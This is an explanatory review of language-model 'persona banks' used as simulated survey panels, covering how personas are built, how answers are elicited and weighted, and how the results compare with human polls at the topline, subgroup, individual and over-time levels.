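# Language-Model Persona Banks as Virtual Survey Panels: Validity, Coverage and Limits

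## What is a persona bank, and why use one instead of a poll?

A persona bank is a stored collection of descriptions of people, real or invented. A researcher gives each description to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has the model answer a survey question as the person described. When the researcher weights and tallies the answers as a pollster would, the bank serves as a persona panel. Each persona answering through the model is a simulated respondent. Researchers also call it a synthetic respondent, and they call a group of them a silicon sample. "Digital twin" properly means a persona that represents one real, identifiable person and uses detailed data about them, though companies often use the term for any persona.

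Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe in unusual detail a panel they built for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of humans. They started with Census Bureau records of 1,000 real adult citizens and added political attitudes estimated from Verasight's earlier interviews. One persona is a Black man between 45 and 64 in a metropolitan part of South Carolina. He has a high school diploma or less and a household income under $25,000. He calls himself an independent and very liberal, did not vote in 2024, and gets his political news from television. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this profile and sixteen questions, including whether Washington, DC should become a state, and the model returned a probability for every possible answer. They repeated this for the other 999 personas and took the weighted average to get the panel's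 topline, its estimate of the share of the whole population choosing each answer.

A run like this can be very quick because no interviewer has to reach anybody. Semafor reported in 2024 that Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated surveys, surveyed about 5,000 simulated respondents in 30 to 90 seconds, for less than a tenth of the price of a human survey. Accuracy varies by question. On DC statehood, the tally by Morris and colleagues differed from the answers of Verasight's human respondents by 8.8 percentage points on average. On approval of President Trump it differed by 2.1 points, about as much as a repeat of the human poll might have. Much of the research on persona panels tries to explain why they match human answers so much better on Trump's approval than on DC statehood.

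### What a poll does

A poll starts with a target population, the people whose opinions the pollster wants to know, and a sampling frame, the list from which the pollster picks them. For example, the American Trends Panel is a standing group of Americans who have agreed to answer surveys for Pew Research Center. Its target population is adults living in the United States outside institutions, and its frame is the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes how Pew mails a letter and an up-front incentive to randomly selected addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Because the selection is random, nearly everyone has a known probability of ending up in the panel, so survey researchers call the panel probability-based. An opt-in survey instead takes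 people who volunteer, often by clicking on an advertisement promising a reward.

The people who answer a poll never quite match the population, so pollsters weight the results, counting some answers more than others until the sample matches reliable benchmarks. Pew's benchmarks include age, education, race, region, religion, party and the 2024 vote. Weighting also lets a pollster over-recruit a group on purpose. For its August 2026 survey, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian member of the panel to have enough respondents to describe the group, then weighted the group down to its true share of the population.

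Random sampling also introduces error. If half the population holds an opinion, then in 95 out of 100 simple random samples of n people, the share who hold it will fall within about 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) of one half. That distance is the margin of error. It is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 1.4 for the 5,166 who took Pew's August survey, though Pew reports 1.6 because unequal weights reduce precision. Subgroup estimates, also called crosstabs, can have much wider margins. The sample had only 252 adults born in 2001 or later, and their margin is 7.5 points.

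A margin of error covers only the chance variation in who gets sampled. A leading question, or a recruiting method that consistently misses one kind of person, produces bias, which does not shrink as the pollster adds respondents. This matters for persona panels because adding respondents costs almost nothing. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, argues that going from 500 simulated respondents to 50,000 adds more draws from the same model but no new information about the public. In the Verasight study, Morris and colleagues went from 500 personas to 5,000, and their average error across all sixteen questions moved only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A margin of error printed beside a persona panel's result therefore does not show how far off the result is.

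### Why anyone wants a substitute

Pew's August survey had a cumulative response rate of about 3%, the product of the rates at four steps. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who agreed were still active members by August 2026. The August survey itself had a response rate of 92%. Weighting can correct for part of this nonresponse, on the assumption that people who answer resemble those of the same age, education, party and so on who don't. Pollsters who call and text strangers get even lower response rates. Morris and colleagues put the share of Americans who will complete an interview that way at 0.5% to 2%.

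Getting even that 3% takes time and money. The August survey spent a week in the field, with email reminders, up to six calls to each panelist who takes the survey by phone, and payments of $5 to $20 per person. Opt-in interviews are much cheaper, but the cost of a large number still adds up, and international surveys take even longer. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the accounting firm Ernst & Young needed six months to survey 3,600 people in 30 countries for a study of wealth.

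Cheap polls have a worse problem, which is that some respondents don't give real answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a test that Pew ran on an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults. The test included four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of the sample said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

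Screening helped only somewhat, and one popular method, matching respondents to voter records, slightly increased the error because it removed honest people who had declined to give their names. Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, so they distort estimates for those groups the most. Pew has a stake in this finding because it runs a rival kind of panel, but the Space Station answers are hard to explain innocently.

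Automation makes survey fraud profitable. Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew's methods work, estimates in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 that someone running five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Cheating on Pew's panel, whose members cannot enrol themselves, might bring in $22. A buyer of opt-in data might fairly ask whether openly artificial respondents are any worse than secretly artificial ones. That is the relevant comparison for many commercial buyers, who were never going to pay for random recruitment. Kennedy acknowledges that opt-in polls often come close to probability-based ones on simple questions put to all adults, such as presidential approval. Persona panels also look best on these questions.

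### What the model does when told to answer as someone

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is, based on its training on an enormous body of writing that includes news, forum arguments and published polls. Placing a profile before the question changes these probabilities. For example, "support" is a more likely answer on DC statehood when the profile includes the words "very liberal" than when it includes a vote for Trump. Given the profile of a man in South Carolina, the model returns whatever its training connects with descriptions like his, along with anything the instructions add, without input from a real person.

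*AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article on Nate Silver's site Silver Bulletin, describes the basic method as writing a demographic profile, asking a language model the question, and repeating this a few thousand times with different profiles. Argyle and colleagues did much the same in 2023 with descriptions of real people from the American National Election Studies, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Commercial versions add more information. Aaru gives its personas the news that such people would probably see, and its competitor Electric Twin uses its clients' own data about their audiences.

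A panel's results can depend surprisingly heavily on its instructions. Morris and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that most people have never thought about obscure policy questions, and that "Don't know" should get between 18% and 35% on such items. This is sensible because models otherwise produce too few undecided people, but it means the panel's "Don't know" share partly reflects the prompt.

### Three claims under one name

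Arguments about persona panels are hard to settle partly because people use the same words for three different claims: that a panel predicts what a poll would find, that it measures opinion, and that it simulates how people would react to something.

The modest claim for a persona bank is that it can predict how people would answer a poll, which anybody can test by running the poll and comparing the results. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, describes his company's task roughly as using a lot of data on 5,000 people to predict how they would answer another question. Morris and colleagues, who are much more sceptical of the results, also class simulated answers as predictions. Using predictions is legitimate, and election forecasters already fill gaps in thin state polling with estimates from national polls and past votes.

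The measurement claim is stronger, and companies usually imply it rather than state it. In March 2026 Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that nearly 60% of respondents, or someone close to them, had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Aaru had produced the figures by simulation. Personas have no pregnancies or relatives, so the 60% is a guess, possibly a good one, at what people would have said. Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios presented the findings as the views of American adults and later had to add a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm.

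Polls are not pure measurement either. Recht (2026), a critic of silicon samples, points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that pollsters use models to correct for the people they fail to reach, and that a century of argument has not settled what "public opinion" is. This makes polls and persona panels somewhat more alike, but pollsters weight answers that people gave, and a persona panel has no such answers to the new question. Silver, in a comment added to the Silver Bulletin article, illustrates the practical consequence with young Black men who voted for Trump. A model can estimate their views tolerably well from past patterns, but if the group changed its mind, the model's estimate would not change, while a pollster would find out by reaching some of them.

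Persona banks can also be used for simulation. Simile's *The Simulation Company*, the manifesto of a start-up founded by Stanford researchers, offers clients the chance to "preview the effect before triggering the cause", for both products and policies. This requires the panel to predict how responses would change as well as what they are now. A panel could match every published topline because its model had learned from the published polls, and still be wrong about the effect of a price rise. It could also predict changes well but get current responses wrong. Recht notes that language models are surprisingly accurate at forecasting the results of randomised trials in new work by Eva Vivalt on trials published in 2026, while disputes over measurement continue.

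Whether a simulated panel does better than a poll depends on what it is meant to measure, as a case that Aaru likes to cite shows. An Ernst & Young survey asked people whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, and 82% said yes. Ned Koh, Aaru's president, told Roytburg that the real figure is more like 20% to 30%, and that Aaru's blind rerun of the survey with simulated respondents gave about 40%. The simulation missed the poll result by 42 points, and it is a worse measure of what heirs expect to do than asking them. But it came closer than the survey to Koh's figure for what heirs actually do. The example comes from the seller, and according to the Silver Bulletin article, the published comparisons of this kind involved no prediction made in advance. Even so, people can be poor guides to their own behaviour, which is a real point in favour of simulation.

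### The case for persona banks

The best argument for persona banks, even if they don't replace polls, is that researchers can ask more of them than of a human panel. Pew's panelists take fewer than two surveys a month on average, and a majority of those who once agreed to join are no longer active. Personas don't drop out, and a researcher can ask one two hundred questions in an afternoon, or the same question in twenty wordings. Starting a new session for each question keeps the persona from remembering the earlier ones, but researchers have to take care to do this. The Verasight panel, for example, answered all sixteen questions in a single prompt. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center adds that a simulated respondent can be asked to explain an answer on the spot, which in an ordinary survey requires another round of fieldwork.

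The most natural use of a persona bank is testing questions before a survey. Slides posted by the National Academies give the example of a diet survey that could ask about fruit in three ways: how often people eat it, how many servings they eat a day, or whether they ate any yesterday. Simulated respondents answer first, so researchers can drop wording that works badly before any person sees it. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the real survey comes afterwards and will probably expose it.

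Some questions can harm the people who are asked them. To learn whether a false rumour about a vaccine spreads alarm, an experimenter has to tell it to people, some of whom may go on believing it. Trying several versions on personas first would at least reduce the number of people exposed. On other topics, people hide the truth. Koh gives the example of people taking GLP-1 drugs, the new weight-loss medicines, who he says do not tell their own families and will not tell a survey. It is unclear what would make a persona's answers more truthful. Koh says Aaru trains on behaviour, such as purchases, and not on what people say in surveys, but he has not disclosed how the system works.

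Persona panels avoid respondent fatigue and interviewer effects, but they can still be biased, and adding more personas does not average that bias away. Sellers go too far when they conclude that a panel without these human failings has no error. The Heartland Forward release, for example, describes Aaru's method as free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects.

Gallup has been more cautious and has ruled out using simulated responses for its published population estimates. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, explains that about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability-based panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup and Simile are using the interviews to build what Gallup calls an agent bank. Gallup hopes to use it to pre-test questions, try out new ideas and model hard-to-reach groups. Early results were close enough to human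 answers for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics the interviews had covered.

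## How are the personas built and turned into survey estimates?

Gallup's agent bank is built from interviews, which are expensive to collect. *German General Personas* (Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier project paid 1,052 people up to $100 each for long interviews, and another paid 2,058 people $37 each to answer 500 questions. Most persona banks use cheaper sources, such as a census file, an old survey or people's social media posts. These contain less about each person, so the builder has to decide whether to leave the gaps or have a language model fill them, and that decision can change the results a lot.

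### Copying real respondents

The most direct method is to rewrite the records of people who have already answered a survey as short self-descriptions. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) did this for thousands of Americans, most of them from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. One persona begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican," then says he is white, male, upper-class and young. The text stops where he would list four words that describe Democrats. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

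Researchers copy personas from real people because the people who wrote a model's training text are not a cross-section of the public. Suppose V is a person's vote and B is their background. The overall vote is then the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V given B) × P(B). Argyle and colleagues take P(V given B) from the model but P(B) from a nationally representative survey, so the model's own skewed mix of backgrounds doesn't enter the estimate. They call this silicon sampling. It works as long as the model gets P(V given B) right, and most disputes about persona panels are about whether it does.

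*Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) describes a way to build personas without individual records. The researcher needs only a group's percentages, such as the share who are women or have a degree, and draws invented people to match. On the 2020 presidential vote, these personas came closer to the real survey's totals than personas copied from its respondents did. That election was an easy test because so much has been written about it, but the result suggests that overall estimates may not depend much on each persona matching a particular person.

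### When the model fills in the rest

Census data seems the natural source for a realistic population, but it typically gives one trait at a time. A builder who draws each trait separately can end up with someone who earns $500,000 and can't afford health insurance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a language model supplies the missing traits instead. They drew 1,000 people for each state and made four grades of persona:

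- Census-only personas, which they call meta personas, have an age, sex, race and state, drawn from Census Bureau data that gives these traits in combination.
- Objective personas add income, education, occupation and similar facts, which a model picks from the Census Bureau's fixed categories.
- Subjective personas add traits such as party, religion, personality scores and hobbies, mostly in the model's own words.
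- Descriptive personas are free-form life sketches that a model writes from the census-only version.

For one persona, census data supplied only the basic details and a model made up the rest. The persona is a 27-year-old Chinese American man who works as a data analyst in Manhattan and earns $185,000. He is a Democrat and an atheist, practises Mandarin in his spare time and taps his feet when concentrating.

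Six open models wrote about a million such personas. The researchers had a model choose a presidential candidate for each one and counted the choices. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, the census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. Results moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona, and the Democrat won every state when the personas had the most model-written detail. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models' training text presumably included those elections' results.

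A left lean in the answering model can't fully explain the bias, because the same model did better with census-only personas. The researchers also ran each model's personas through the other models and found the same kind of bias. Yi-34B-Chat was an exception, leaning strongly right in its 2020 simulation. Prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

The drift also appeared on twenty questions about topics other than elections, such as consumer choices and education. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one, liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results show which way the personas' answers shifted but not how far they were from people's actual answers. On 500 questions from Pew's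 surveys, which do have human answers, the grade of persona affected accuracy more on some topics than on others.

Li and colleagues attribute the drift to models writing flattering biographies. Tone-scoring software rated the personas as more positive and more subjective as the detail increased. The descriptive personas for Florida are full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", and hardship is absent. The explanation is plausible, but the cheerfulness and the drift rise together across only four grades of detail, which doesn't establish that one causes the other. The work was published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper calling for a rigorous science of persona generation.

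Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, ran some of the same personas through a newer model whose training data stops in June 2024, before the election. Across nine states, the census-only personas correctly predicted the winner in all but Nevada. The objective personas did so in five, and gave the Democrats a larger share in every state.

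Six of the nine states were safe, so getting eight right is less impressive than it sounds. In California, 98.2% of the census-only personas chose Kamala Harris and none chose Donald Trump, while the real split was 58.7% to 38.5%. Every Black persona voted for Harris, compared with about 83% of real Black voters. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 the backgrounds of 2,882 real people who had reported their 2024 vote. It predicted 61.0% of their votes correctly, compared with 64.8% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and 53% for guessing Harris every time.

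Li and Yao also found a case where extra detail helped. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict how 100 Pew respondents had answered a question on whether modern medical treatments are worth their cost, which splits Americans almost evenly. With 33 background facts per person, the model got 59% right. Adding 30 of each person's own answers about health habits and beliefs raised this to 75%. These added facts came from the respondents themselves, whereas a model had made up the details that hurt the election simulations.

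### Life stories first, demographics afterwards

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, reverse the usual order by prompting a model with little more than "Tell me about yourself" and letting it write a life story. One narrator, in his or her sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods, with Kool-Aid and powdered milk for breakfast. Moon and colleagues use base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, because they found the opinions of chat models heavily skewed, often towards liberal views.

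A story like this may never mention the narrator's education or income, so the researchers have the model answer demographic questions as the narrator several times, which gives a probability for each trait. To score how well a story matches a real survey respondent, they multiply the probabilities of that respondent's traits. If the answers make a narrator 90% likely to be a woman, 70% likely to be over 65 and 50% likely to have no degree, the score for a real woman over 65 without a degree is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.315. The researchers then either give each respondent the best-matching story, even if several respondents share one, or pair respondents and stories one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. Finally, they add the real respondent's demographics to the story. On three Pew surveys, this matched the human answers up to 18% better than earlier ways of describing a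 persona.

Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, turned the method into a public website with 35,000 stored backstories. A user writes a questionnaire, specifies a population such as women aged 18 to 24, and gets back tallied answers. The model is shown each persona's earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The team reran three Pew surveys and measured how far the answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ones. On biomedical and food issues, the best version scored 0.147, the better of two short demographic descriptions scored 0.235, and the human benchmark was 0.057. Backstories thus closed about half of the gap between the demographic description and the human benchmark. Yu and colleagues state that the platform does not replace studies with human participants.

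### Using a national survey

Persona builders who want only real details can get many of them from a general social survey. Rupprecht and colleagues turned all 5,246 participants in Germany's 2023 survey (ALLBUS) into personas. One is a 50-year-old man in a large West German city who does assembly work and takes home between €1,250 and €1,374 a month. He wants to limit immigration from outside the EU and would tell friends and colleagues his political opinions to exert influence.

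The survey has hundreds of variables, so the researchers ranked them by how well each one helped predict the others. They then tested how many to include, using 27 questions kept out of the personas. The best results came from Llama 3.3 70B with basic demographics plus only the top two attributes, which were the immigration and free-speech items in the example above. Adding more attributes made this model's results worse. On 13 of the 27 questions, it beat a conventional statistical model trained on up to 512 respondents, despite having no training examples itself.

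This seems to conflict with Li and Yao, who got better results by adding more real detail. The most likely explanation is that the details differed in relevance. Li and Yao added health beliefs to predict an opinion on health, while the German ranking favors attributes that are useful on average, most of which help little in predicting answers to any particular question.

The German study also found that replacing the representative collection of personas with 500 students, 500 conservatives or 500 people with high incomes hardly changed the overall accuracy. A popular set of invented personas not based on survey data did about as well. The mix of personas may therefore matter little, probably because the model's answers depend only weakly on who the persona is.

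### Posts, reviews and purchases

Personas can also be built from people's social media posts rather than their answers to questions. For *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) collected posts from Bluesky and kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years. They sampled about 3,000 of these users, removed handles and links, and had a mid-sized open model write each user's life story from the posts. One narrator met his wife while studying psychology at university and dislikes non-fiction. He comes from a wealthy family, but also wants to help his immigrant parents with their living expenses.

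Contradictions like that one appeared in 18% of these personas, compared with 63% of Moon and colleagues' backstories and 4% of a set that people wrote by hand. Using real posts evidently helps to make personas more consistent, but it improved survey accuracy only modestly. On a Pew survey about AI and human enhancement, the Bluesky personas scored 0.38 on the same distance measure, against 0.43 for the backstories and 0.08 for the human benchmark. On biomedical and food issues, both methods scored 0.35.

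That 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the 0.147 that Yu and colleagues got on the same survey with the same general method. The human benchmarks in the two studies agree, so the gap must come from the stories, the answering models or other details of the set-up. This gap is much larger than the difference between Bluesky personas and invented ones, so comparisons between construction methods are hard to trust unless everything else stays the same.

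Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, held the rest of the set-up fixed. The team, mostly at Amazon, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. One persona, built from survey answers and known demographics, is a 33-year-old Black man in the Northeast who works in school administration, attends a Protestant church every week and calls himself a moderate Democrat. The team ran thirty personas for each demographic group and compared their answers with those of real group members. The main measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

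On the General Social Survey, a major American academic survey, the film-review personas had an error of 0.169 and the shopping personas had an error of 0.163. The error was also 0.169 when the model received no information about the group, and 0.151 when it received a single label, such as "You are Male". Part of the problem was that Claude had to guess each reviewer's or shopper's demographics, so some personas ended up in the wrong group. Using survey respondents with known demographics, sorted correctly, usually reduced the error, though often not below that of the single label.

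Only the personas built from the target survey itself clearly beat the label. Given each person's true demographics and 80% of their General Social Survey answers, these personas had an average error of 0.134 on the remaining questions, against 0.149 for the label, and did better in all three random splits. This is useful to someone who wants to add questions to a long survey they already have, but the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to turn purchase records into a survey panel.

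### Getting an answer out of the model

Once a persona is built, the researcher still has to choose how to get answers from it. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open models and four political surveys from the United States and Germany, using 32 million simulated answers. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) now offers most of these methods.

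The simplest way to get a persona's answer is to restrict the model to the listed options and record its choice. Ahnert and colleagues found that this worked best overall for predicting individuals' answers, and that letting the model reason before choosing did not consistently help. But adding up these choices can distort the survey estimate. If 70% of people like a persona would say yes, a good guess for each of them is yes, so the total comes out near 100% yes. Lee and colleagues saw this in their pilot, where many answer options got no votes.

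Asking the same persona again adds little variety to the answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test in which 31 models each answered the item "I don't like changes" twenty times for each of thirty personas. On a five-point scale, the repeated answers had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, so nearly all the variety came from differences between the personas.

Another method reads the model's probabilities for "A", "B" and "C" as the next word instead of sampling answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this method by telling a model a biased coin's exact chance of landing heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The model's next-word probabilities were far from the stated chance. When they asked for thirty flips in a row, or for the probability itself, the answers were much closer.

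They found the same pattern with real opinions. For groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country, GPT-4's stated percentages differed from the human distribution by 0.229, again in total variation distance. The difference was 0.278 for a sequence of thirty simulated answers and 0.550 for the model's internal probabilities, which was worse than the 0.363 from assuming that every option is equally popular. Some early studies of whether models can represent groups relied on internal probabilities, so they probably understated what the models could do. Ahnert and colleagues also found that asking for percentages gave the best match to groups.

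Meister and colleagues have reservations about their own best result. On two datasets, they also asked people to guess how various groups would answer. The people's guesses were off by 0.250 and GPT-4's by 0.204. They argue that nobody would publish a survey of Republicans made up of other people's guesses about Republicans, and that the models were only a little better. Those models are now several generations old, but the objection is to relying on guesses at all, as much as to their accuracy.

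Lee and colleagues argue that personas are useful even if a model can state the percentages for a whole group, because personas show variation within the group and let a researcher inspect the description behind each answer. A bank also allows crosstabs that nobody planned in advance. Lee and colleagues' results with a single label, though, give more reason to question whether a thousand personas are needed. They combine the two approaches, as the Verasight study did, by asking for percentages for each persona.

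### From sentences to a rating scale

Rating scales cause a further problem, because models asked for a number from 1 to 5 tend to pick the middle. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, studied this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used data from 9,300 Americans who had rated how likely they were to buy products based on 57 ideas for personal care products. The Americans mostly answered 4 or 5, while GPT-4o, answering as people with the same demographics, mostly answered 3.

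They solve this by letting the persona reply in words and working out the rating afterwards. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares the reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.78. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and dividing by their total gives 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, so the reply counts mostly as a 4 or a 5. The researchers average these percentages over six sets of reference statements and then over all the personas.

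With this method, the similarity between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. The ranking of products also improved. The researchers correlated the simulated and human average ratings across the 57 products, then divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, which is roughly the highest correlation a simulation could be expected to reach. Direct ratings reached about 80% of that maximum and the text method 90%.

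Another test used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash without the demographics. Similarity to human ratings reached its highest value, 0.91, but the score for ranking products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. A panel can evidently reproduce how people use a scale while poorly predicting which products they prefer.

These are some of the best results for any persona panel, but they have two large limitations. The researchers wrote the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the statements may work less well on others. The surveys also recorded what people said they would buy, not what they bought, and the two can differ widely, as with the heirs in Ernst & Young's survey.

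Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a version of the method on 69 test replies across eight subjects. It gave exactly the intended rating about two-thirds of the time, or 77% with a different embedding model. Reference statements in everyday wording scored 29 points higher than those in formal survey language, a large effect from a choice that most readers of a result will never see. Asking Claude to rate the replies directly was more accurate, at 87%. Vera Pichardo still prefers the embedding method because a model that grades its own kind of text is not an independent judge.

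### Weighting the answers

The last step is poststratification, which weights the answers so that each demographic cell counts in proportion to its share of the population. For example, if a persona bank built from social media had too many young graduates, poststratification would give each of their answers less weight.

| Cell | Personas in bank | Share of population | Personas saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
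| Under 50, degree | 400 | 20% | 70% |
| Under 50, no degree | 300 | 35% | 50% |
| 50 and over, degree | 200 | 15% | 60% |
| 50 and over, no degree | 100 | 30% | 30% |

A plain tally gives 280 + 150 + 120 + 30 = 580 yes answers, or 58%. The weighted estimate multiplies each cell's yes share by its population share and adds the results: 0.20 × 70 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.30 × 30 = 49.5%, just under half. Each persona in the last cell counts three times because that cell makes up 10% of the bank but 30% of the population, while each young graduate counts as half.

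This weighting uses the same calculation as silicon sampling, and it corrects only the mix of people. Suppose that 45% of real people over 50 without a degree would say yes, but only 30% of their personas do. The weighted estimate is then 4.5 points below the true figure of 54%, while the unweighted tally is 4 points above it, so weighting makes the estimate slightly worse in this case. A pollster has to assume only that the older non-graduates who didn't answer resemble those who did, but the builder of a persona panel has to assume that the model is right about the whole group.

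## What would show that a persona panel measures public opinion?

The obvious way to test a persona panel is to ask real people the same questions and compare the answers. The comparison can be made at five levels: the topline, subgroup estimates, individual answers, the relations between answers, and change over time. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next, so what a match proves depends on the level compared.

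### Right in total, wrong in every group

Take an invented yes-or-no question to which 53% of the public would say yes.

| Group | Share of population | Real people saying yes | Personas saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Independents | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| Republicans | 30% | 40% | 16% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53% | 53% |

The topline is exactly right because the extra yes answers among Democrats and independents cancel the missing ones among Republicans. But the panel would show a gap of 74 points between the parties instead of 30. Such errors occur in practice. Pew Research Center found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes earlier Verasight tests in which toplines were within four points of the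 human figures but subgroup errors averaged about ten.

A panel can also get the groups right and the individuals wrong. If 60% of a group would say yes, a program that randomly answers yes for each member with 60% probability will reproduce the group's total, but it will match a given person's answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Predicting yes for everyone matches 60% of people but puts the group's total at 100%. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found this conflict when three models predicted the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. Writing the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on one question but made its overall distribution fit worse. The agreement score gives partial credit for near misses, and it can rise when predictions become more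 spread out even if they get no closer to the truth, as happened here.

Perfect agreement with individuals is out of reach because people change their answers when asked again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) recounts the results of the project that paid about 2,000 people to answer 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the held-back answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The same twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested, so accuracy on individual answers didn't carry over to predicting how people respond to a change.

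Relations between answers are easier to overlook. Suppose half the public supports a carbon tax, half supports stricter gun laws, and 45% support both. If half the personas support each policy but hold the two views independently, both toplines are right but only 25% support both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's full set of answers as a point and measure how far each real respondent is from the nearest simulated one. On two American surveys, all six models they tested did worse under the main settings than a program that drew each answer separately from the human totals. This is a serious failure, because that program ignores relations between answers altogether.

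In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas from the background and past answers of members of a Dutch probability-based panel, then used them to predict the same people's later answers. The personas brought the distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual answers rose only from 48% without any personal information to 53% with the best personas. When the researchers clustered the humans and the personas by their answers, the two sets of clusters mostly matched no better than chance.

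A panel's ability to track change over time needs a separate test. If support for a policy falls from 50% to 44% and a panel estimates 47% both times, its average error is only three points, but it has missed the decline.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that the intended use should decide which level matters, and they refuse to combine the levels into a single score. Somebody filling in missing answers needs accurate predictions for individuals, while a sociologist comparing countries needs accurate differences between countries. In their test on European attitudes to AI, conventional statistical models predicted individuals best but understated how much people's answers varied. Some language models reproduced that variation better but predicted individuals worse.

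### Three ways to measure the gap

Most comparisons of a panel with a poll use one of three measures. Suppose people and two persona panels answer the same five-option question.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Panel A | 10% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Panel B | 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

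**Mean absolute error** is the average gap across the options. Each panel is off by 10 points on two options and right on three, so its error is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 4 points.

**Total variation distance** is the share of answers that would have to change. It is half the sum of the gaps, or (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points (0.10), again for both panels.

**Wasserstein distance** also counts how far those answers would have to move. Panel A has 10% of its answers one step from where they belong, so its distance is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Panel B has 10% of its answers four steps away, so its distance is 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. For more complicated cases, the tester calculates running totals for each distribution from the left and adds up the gaps between them. Panel B's running totals are 10%, 40%, 65% and 80%, against 20%, 50%, 75% and 90% for people, and the four 10-point gaps again give 0.40.

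Only the Wasserstein distance reflects that Panel B turned enthusiasts into opponents, but it requires ordered options, so it can't be used for a question about which candidate people prefer. Mean absolute error shrinks as the number of options grows, even when the same share of answers is misplaced. The 4 points above mean that 10% of answers are misplaced, but on a yes-or-no question they would mean 4%. A seller's average error of "only four points" is hard to interpret without knowing how many options the questions had.

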